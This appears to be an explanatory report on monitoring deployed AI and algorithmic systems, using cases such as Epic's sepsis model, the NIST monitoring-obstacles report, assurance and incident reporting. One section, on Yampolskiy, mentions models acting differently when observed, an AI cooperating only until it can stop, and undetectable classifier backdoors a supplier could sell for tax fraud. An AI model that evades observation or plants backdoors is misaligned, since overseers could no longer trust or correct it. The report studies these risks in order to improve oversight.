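The first row is not strictly comparable with the others because the 2021 study defined sepsis differently. Wong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running both versions on the same patients in four hospital groups. The old version scored between 65% and 84%, and the new one did better in every group. This is good evidence that the redesign improved the model.

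It is much weaker evidence that patients are better off. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure deaths. They tested a version that was already sending alerts. An alert may lead a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. They think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change and the hospitals had used the old alerts. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in one hospital group to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

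Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, tested the model before using it, which avoided the problem of alerts changing behaviour. For almost six months in 2024 the model scored patients without showing the results to anyone. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compares those scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. Among the same patients, there were 5,832 cases under one definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third. The AUROC ranged from 85% to 94% depending on the definition. Using only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, lowered the AUROC for the definition the model was trained on from 89% to 75%. So the new version does seem to have some ability to predict sepsis before doctors act, but it is less accurate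 then than it is overall.

The Tufts study also raises a doubt about how researchers evaluate these models. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explain that most evaluations give each patient a single score. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for anyone else the highest score of the whole stay. A nurse looking at an alert can't choose the score this way, because it requires knowing what happened later. When the researchers instead checked each hour's prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC dropped from 86% to 62%, and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

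Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for some hours after the first, which Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 53%, probably because an early false alarm muted the later, correct one. Their study is a preprint from one hospital group, and it tested the model without local training, which may have made the model look worse. The result still gives hospitals good reason to measure the effect of muting alerts before they rely on it.

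Many hospitals have not changed versions. Dutta and colleagues report that in May 2025, by Epic's count, 125 healthcare organisations used the first version and 78 used the second. By August, 95 used the second, but more than 100 still used the first, four years after the Michigan study. Installing the second version takes work. Mass General Brigham, for example, had to match the model's inputs to its own records and train it on about 250,000 visits.

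### Who noticed, and how soon?

| | San Francisco | Amsterdam | Epic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What revealed the problem | Rising segregation and unhappy parents | Wrong flags, counted by group | Alerts compared with patients' records |
| Whose findings came first | The school district's | The city's | Researchers at a hospital |
| Response | A vote to replace the system | An end to the pilot | A second version |
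| Time from first use to response | 7 years | Less than a year | 4 years |
| Latest known position | Redesign under way (2021) | Caseworkers select by hand (2025) | Both versions in use (2025) |

In San Francisco and Amsterdam, the operators' own findings led to the decisions, but affected people had spoken up earlier. San Francisco's African American Parent Advisory Council gave the district its views on school assignment in 2017, the year before the vote. Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to stop 20 months before it did. Neither group could stop the system, though Groot Wassink's worry about criticism suggests officials were thinking about public opposition when they read the figures.

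The patients affected by Epic's model could hardly have reported its failures. Unlike parents, who know which school their child got, a patient with sepsis does not know that a program failed to warn the doctor. Doctors could see the false alerts, but finding the missed cases required going through thousands of records. The Michigan researchers were outsiders to Epic, but they could do the study because their hospital system had the scores and the patients' records.

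The table makes the duration of the harm look more certain than it is, because deciding against a system does not itself end the harm. San Francisco kept its algorithm after voting against it, and some hospitals were still using Epic's first version in 2025, seven years after its release. Amsterdam's pilot lasted only a few months, but the caseworkers' bias existed before Smart Check and has continued since. The kinds of harm also differ. A child may spend years at a worse school. A missed sepsis alert does no harm if a doctor notices the illness anyway, and the Michigan figures do not show how many patients suffered because nobody noticed.

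Amsterdam probably acted fastest because it had decided what to measure before the pilot and its caseworkers could take over immediately. It also risked less disruption, because no other organisation depended on Smart Check. San Francisco had to place thousands of children every year and could not simply switch its system off.

### The trouble with public cases

These three cases are known because somebody published the results, so they can't show how often such systems fail or how often operators catch the failures. Suppose 100 cities each use a welfare algorithm, and 50 of the algorithms are biased. Twenty cities test theirs, find bias in ten, and announce it. Journalists expose two more among the other 80 cities. From the published cases, operators would appear to have caught ten of 12 biased algorithms, or 83%, when they had actually caught ten of 50, or 20%.

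A collection of scandals may also make monitoring look slower than it is, because the news seldom covers systems that work or faults that an operator notices in the first week and quietly fixes. A government's openness affects which cases become known. Lighthouse Reports had to fight for more than a year to get material like Amsterdam's in other investigations, so the public knows more about Amsterdam's mistakes than about those of less open governments, whose systems may be worse.

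The cases also don't prove what monitoring achieved. Nobody can compare San Francisco with an identical city whose board never looked at segregation, and Epic might have revised its model without the Michigan study. Three cases are too few to show whether operators, outsiders or affected people make the best monitors, especially when the systems differ so much.

To find out how often monitoring works, researchers would have to choose systems before knowing how they turned out. They could pick systems at random from a public list, such as the Dutch Algorithm Register, and follow each one for several years, including those nobody complains about. They would still miss unregistered systems.

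## Why does monitoring often not happen, or change nothing?

People who build, buy and study AI mostly agree that somebody should check systems after launch. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked them what gets in the way. It held three online workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. NIST published the results in March 2026 as report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which divides monitoring into six categories. The examples below are invented.

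| Category | Question | What the tax department might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How often the algorithm flags honest taxpayers |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | How many hours a month the chatbot is down |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people, and of high quality? | Whether taxpayers understand the chatbot's answers |
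| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Whether anyone can trick the chatbot into revealing records |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether staff keep the logs for long enough |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Whether people stop claiming exemptions for fear of investigation |

Many of the values in value sensitive design fall under human factors or large-scale impacts. Rao and colleagues list more problems for human factors than for any other category. For example, developers know little about who uses their systems or what those people are trying to do. Participants were still asking how to define a large-scale impact.

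Other obstacles affected every category. Practitioners lacked trusted methods, could not see enough of the systems they were meant to monitor, and struggled to keep up with suppliers' new releases. They also had weak incentives and too little money and staff. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others did not know what to do when a monitor found something odd, which means an organisation can collect data for years without changing anything.

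The workshops are good evidence of which obstacles practitioners recognise, but not of how common each one is. Of the 157 people at the largest workshop, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distribution platforms, though people could choose more than one role. Organisations that have never thought of monitoring their systems probably sent nobody. Participants may also have found it easier to blame costs or missing standards than their own employer's reluctance. Nobody tested whether removing an obstacle led to more monitoring.

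### Who would pay for it?

Monitoring mainly protects people who do not pay for it. Suppose monitoring its algorithm properly would cost the tax department €300,000 a year. This would spare honest taxpayers €1 million in accountants' fees, lost time and delayed refunds, but save the department only €100,000, mostly from fewer appeals. Monitoring would be well worth it for society, but the department would lose €200,000 a year.

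A private supplier has the same problem, and it also has competitors. If it pays for monitoring, it has to charge more or launch later than a rival that does not. One workshop participant said suppliers needed customers' support to build monitoring tools, because customers otherwise had no reason to pay extra for them. Customers will rarely ask for a tool that mainly protects somebody else. A legal duty to monitor can help, because a supplier loses less by monitoring if its rivals have to do it too.

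Software such as Anthropic's Clio can sort conversations cheaply, but human review is far more expensive. If an inspector needs four hours to check a declaration, checking the roughly 2,060 honest declarations the tax department needs to detect a 4-point gap would keep about five inspectors busy for a year. Monitoring AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, may also make the product worse. Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues expect developers to accept a "monitorability tax", such as using a slightly weaker model because its reasoning is easier to follow.

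Organisations also struggle to hire people who can monitor AI systems. One participant warned that an organisation without them may have blind spots and be overconfident. Another described waiting months, even when money was available, for a new employee to start or for a study involving people to be approved, including studies exempt from full ethical review. The system may have changed by the time the study begins, but abolishing the paperwork would not be a good solution because some of it protects the people being studied.

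### Reasons not to look

A department that never compares its algorithm's results across ethnic groups has no document showing that the algorithm is biased. If it makes the comparison and finds a gap, its own report may become the best evidence against it in court. Workshop participants said that some organisations have an incentive to hide information that would be useful to society but embarrassing to them. Rao and colleagues also cite transparency research that found companies disclose little partly because of legal exposure and trade secrets.

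Legislators could reduce this fear by promising that nobody will publish what an organisation reports or punish the organisation for it. But Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, warn that where governments have offered full confidentiality, commercial interests can conflict with public safety. If only the company and the regulator know about a fault, nobody else can press them to fix it. It might be better to penalise operators more heavily for failing to look for faults than for faults they find, report and correct, so that they would be safer having the evidence than not having it.

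### Information that nobody holds in full

Even an organisation willing to monitor its AI system may see only part of what is happening. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) describes how information about an AI product is split among the companies that supply it, the people who use it and the people it affects. The table applies this to the tax department's chatbot.

| Who | What they can see | What they tend to miss |
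|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | How it trained and tested the model | What customers use the model for |
| Host, the company whose computers run it | How heavily each customer uses it | What happens after an answer |
| Tax department | Conversations, payments and complaints | When and how the model changed |
| Taxpayer | The answer, and what it cost her | Whether anyone else got the same answer |

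One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and runs the application, so it sees much more than a developer whose model reaches the public through other firms. Mistral, for example, developed a model that Microsoft hosts and other firms build applications on.

Suppose the supplier of the tax department's model releases a new version, and the chatbot starts to give wrong advice on payment plans. The department sees missed payments but doesn't know that the model has changed, and the supplier, which does know, doesn't see the missed payments. Their contract may forbid them to share this information. The department also won't see anything its staff do with other chatbots on their own phones, which workshop participants considered a real gap.

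Whether monitoring finds a problem may depend on how much access the monitor has. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed. A deployer that buys a finished model usually lacks that access too. When a model's weights are openly published, there may also be no central host, so usage data can be scattered across thousands of computers.

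### What organisations disclose

Hardly anyone has measured how much monitoring organisations do. The available figures, such as the 9% of registered medical AI tools with a plan for surveillance after launch, show what people planned or wrote down. They may have done more or less monitoring than that.

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers publish about their large models. Rao and colleagues used the 2024 edition because the 2025 one came out after they finished collecting papers. According to the 2024 report, developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors use and shares what it learns. Stein and Dunlop add that developers disclose less about what happens after launch than about how they build their models. In 2024 they also found that AI companies had declined to commit to sharing such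 information with public bodies.

A company's disclosures are only a rough guide to its monitoring. It may watch its users closely and publish nothing, or publish a long policy that no one follows. Companies that report on misuse may still leave out what outsiders need to judge them. Research cited by Rao and colleagues found little information about how developers respond when people break their rules, or whether those people can appeal.

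### Finding a harm without the power to fix it

The person who discovers a problem often cannot change the system. In *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021) study this difficulty in app platforms and blockchains (shared records of transactions kept by many computers). They define power as the ability to get a design decision made even when others resist, and identify four factors that affect what designers can do.

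Whether monitoring leads to changes depends partly on how centralised the system is. Apple can decide alone what iPhone apps may do, but the blockchain Ethereum has no owner. When an attacker took assets worth about $55 million, Ethereum's core developers wrote an update to undo the theft. The update could work only if the people running the network's computers installed it. Most did, but a minority refused and kept using the old version, so the network split in two.

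What a designer can change also depends on whether they work at the core of a system or at its edge. In 2017 Apple stopped apps from reading the addresses of devices connected to an iPhone, because some apps were using them to work out people's locations without permission. This protected users' privacy, but it also broke apps that needed the addresses to offer network services, and the developers of those apps could not restore the access themselves.

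A platform can prevent a design in advance by not providing the data it needs, or reject an app after it is finished. Power can also affect any phase of value sensitive design. A platform may impose its own definition of privacy, rank privacy above other values, or decide which technical means are available to protect it.

A tax department that builds its chatbot on a supplier's model is at the edge of a centralised system. Even with clear evidence that the model gives worse answers in one minority language, the department cannot repair the model itself. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that developers at the edge of such systems can hardly apply value sensitive design in any meaningful way. None of their cases is an AI system, and their conclusion seems too strong for a deployer that can easily change suppliers. It is more convincing for a small firm whose whole business depends on one model.

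Concentrated power can also speed up a correction. Apple improved privacy in every iPhone app with a single change, and a supplier that repairs its model can fix the problem for all its customers at once. But everyone then depends on that company's willingness to act. In a decentralised system nobody has to wait for one company, but people who disagree about a value may block each other's solutions.

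Jacobs and colleagues advise designers to consider how power is distributed before they choose a platform, and to keep watching it afterwards. They admit that this is too much work for a small team and want regulators to take on part of it. Competition authorities could give developers more platforms to choose from. The EU could also ban dominant platforms from preventing business customers from complaining to the authorities, as its Digital Markets Act, then a proposal, would do. Customers with evidence of harm could then take it to someone with the power to act.

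### Can anyone monitor the most advanced systems?

The obstacles so far are practical, and money, laws or better contracts could reduce them. In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that there is a deeper obstacle, because nobody can monitor advanced AI well enough to predict all of its capabilities before they appear.

His definition of monitoring is much stricter than the usual one. He writes it as M(A): I → P(U), where A is the AI system, I is the set of inputs it might receive, U is the set of advanced capabilities it might show, and P(U) is the set of all combinations of those capabilities. Since each capability can be present or absent, 20 capabilities give more than a million combinations. A system is highly monitorable only if someone can accurately predict which combination it will show for every input. Detecting a harm only after it starts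 does not meet this standard.

Yampolskiy gives more than a dozen arguments, which support different conclusions. Several are about unexpected skills. Large models have shown skills that their developers did not train them for, and nobody can test for a skill that nobody has thought of. Some researchers reply that smaller models already had these skills in weaker form, so they are less surprising than they seem. Yampolskiy answers that this does not help with skills that people never test. Such skills are a good reason not to rely on tests before launch. He also says that emergent properties are unpredictable by definition, but this does not show how many of a system's capabilities are emergent.

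Other arguments are that AI systems act faster than people can react, that there may be too many of them to watch, and that a system much more intelligent than people might do things they cannot comprehend. Speed matters a great deal if a program can crash a financial market in seconds, but it matters less for the tax algorithm, since a gap between ethnic groups builds up over months and the department can delay any penalty for a week. People can also notice what a system does to them without understanding how it works. For example, a taxpayer knows that her refund has not arrived even if no one can explain the network's weights.

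Yampolskiy also fears that an advanced system might cooperate only until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. Some models already seem to behave differently when they detect that someone is observing them. People can hide things in models too. Yampolskiy cites Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), who showed mathematically that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. That person can then use a secret key to change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

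This is a serious risk for the tax department. A dishonest supplier could sell clients a small change to their declarations that stops the algorithm from flagging them. Inspecting the algorithm might never reveal this, but investigating a random sample of unflagged declarations could reveal the unpaid tax, though not how the fraud worked. If only a few people used the backdoor, the sample would probably miss them.

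Yampolskiy calls continuous monitoring after launch crucial for detecting drift, bias and attacks. He also suggests keeping full logs, inviting people to attack a system to find its weaknesses, and having AI systems monitor one another. But he warns that a monitor capable enough to understand a very advanced system may itself need monitoring. He therefore argues against relying completely on monitoring, but his argument doesn't justify abandoning it.

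Partial monitoring is more useful when people can recover from the harms it misses. If monitoring catches six out of ten faults in a tax algorithm, many people are better off, and the department can compensate people for the other four once it learns of them. Catching six out of ten is not enough when a single undetected failure could kill thousands of people. Yampolskiy's argument is strongest as a reason not to release such a system.

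### Should governments collect the data?

Stein and colleagues want governments to take the lead, because they can require companies to hand over information that outsiders never see. A government could combine data on which organisations use a model, what people do with it, and what harm follows. It might learn, for example, that hundreds of employers screen job applicants with the same few systems. A bias that looks minor at one employer could then shut the same people out of a large part of the labour market.

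One proposal is for governments to start by collecting fairly simple facts, such as how much each industry and region uses a model, what people use it for, how often it is unavailable, and whether it can operate other tools. Similar arrangements already exist. Britain's Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies and can legally require businesses to answer surveys. Governments could first ask AI companies to share data voluntarily, but the most willing companies would probably provide the most data, so officials would learn least about the others.

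This remedy deals directly with split information. It is less suited to finding a particular harm, since officials can't tell from how often tax offices use a model whether it treats taxpayers fairly. It would mainly help officials decide where to look. They would still need data on outcomes for different groups, and enough staff to analyse it.

Monitoring also gives governments more power over citizens. Stein and Dunlop warn that state scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. Collecting totals for each industry is much safer than collecting individual messages, and some researchers would restrict closer monitoring to businesses that work in high-risk industries or use autonomous agents. Governments may also run the AI systems being monitored. A finance ministry that ran both a tax algorithm and the office that collected data on it could avoid embarrassment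 by not asking certain questions. An independent statistics office or parliament's auditors would be better placed to ask them.

### Would outside assurance help?

Independent specialists could also examine a system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea of assurance from accounting. In their terms, an audit mainly checks a finished system's results, while assurance also examines how an organisation builds and runs the system, starting from the first idea. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to affected people, collects data and documents, and rates each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The final report recommends improvements and grades the whole system, and one possible grade is that the assessor had too little access to judge.

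Researchers interviewed 11 people to assess two tools, one that sorted documents at a large company and one that a public agency used to allocate housing assistance. A manager at the company said it had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and a designer said nobody had asked for the tool. At the housing agency, a staff member who would use the tool wanted to know how it affected people afterwards but had no way to find out. An assessor who looked only at the models' accuracy would have missed both problems.

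Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary. They tested their own method on only two systems, neither in regular use at the time, and did not collect data on the systems' results. They interviewed no one from the communities affected and did not follow up to see whether either organisation improved. The accounting firm PwC, which could benefit from a market for AI assurance, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the research.

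Incentives are a bigger difficulty. One of six outside experts interviewed could not imagine any organisation he or she had worked with agreeing to such an examination. If assurance is voluntary, organisations with good systems are the most likely to volunteer, and others may use a favourable report as advertising. An assessor whom the client chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the assessor and charging the operator a fee. Assessors would also need access to results, since good procedures do not guarantee that a system treats people well.

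### Pooling reports of harm

Participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations do not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, and that existing databases use different criteria. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a system like those that collect reports of side effects in medicine and safety problems in transport. Developers and the organisations that use their models would report incidents in a standard form.

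Shared reports can reveal a fault that looks like bad luck to each organisation. Suppose 50 tax offices use the same model, and each finds two cases a year in which its chatbot failed to mention the right to appeal. Any one office might reasonably blame unusual questions. An agency that received all 100 reports would have good reason to suspect the model. Reports would be less likely to reveal harms that individuals cannot notice, such as a slight bias across thousands of decisions, so those would still require statistical monitoring.

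Stein and colleagues note that accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. A reporting system for AI should therefore specify who must respond. For example, if ten tax offices reported the same fault, the supplier might have 30 days to investigate and publish its findings, after which a regulator could restrict the model.
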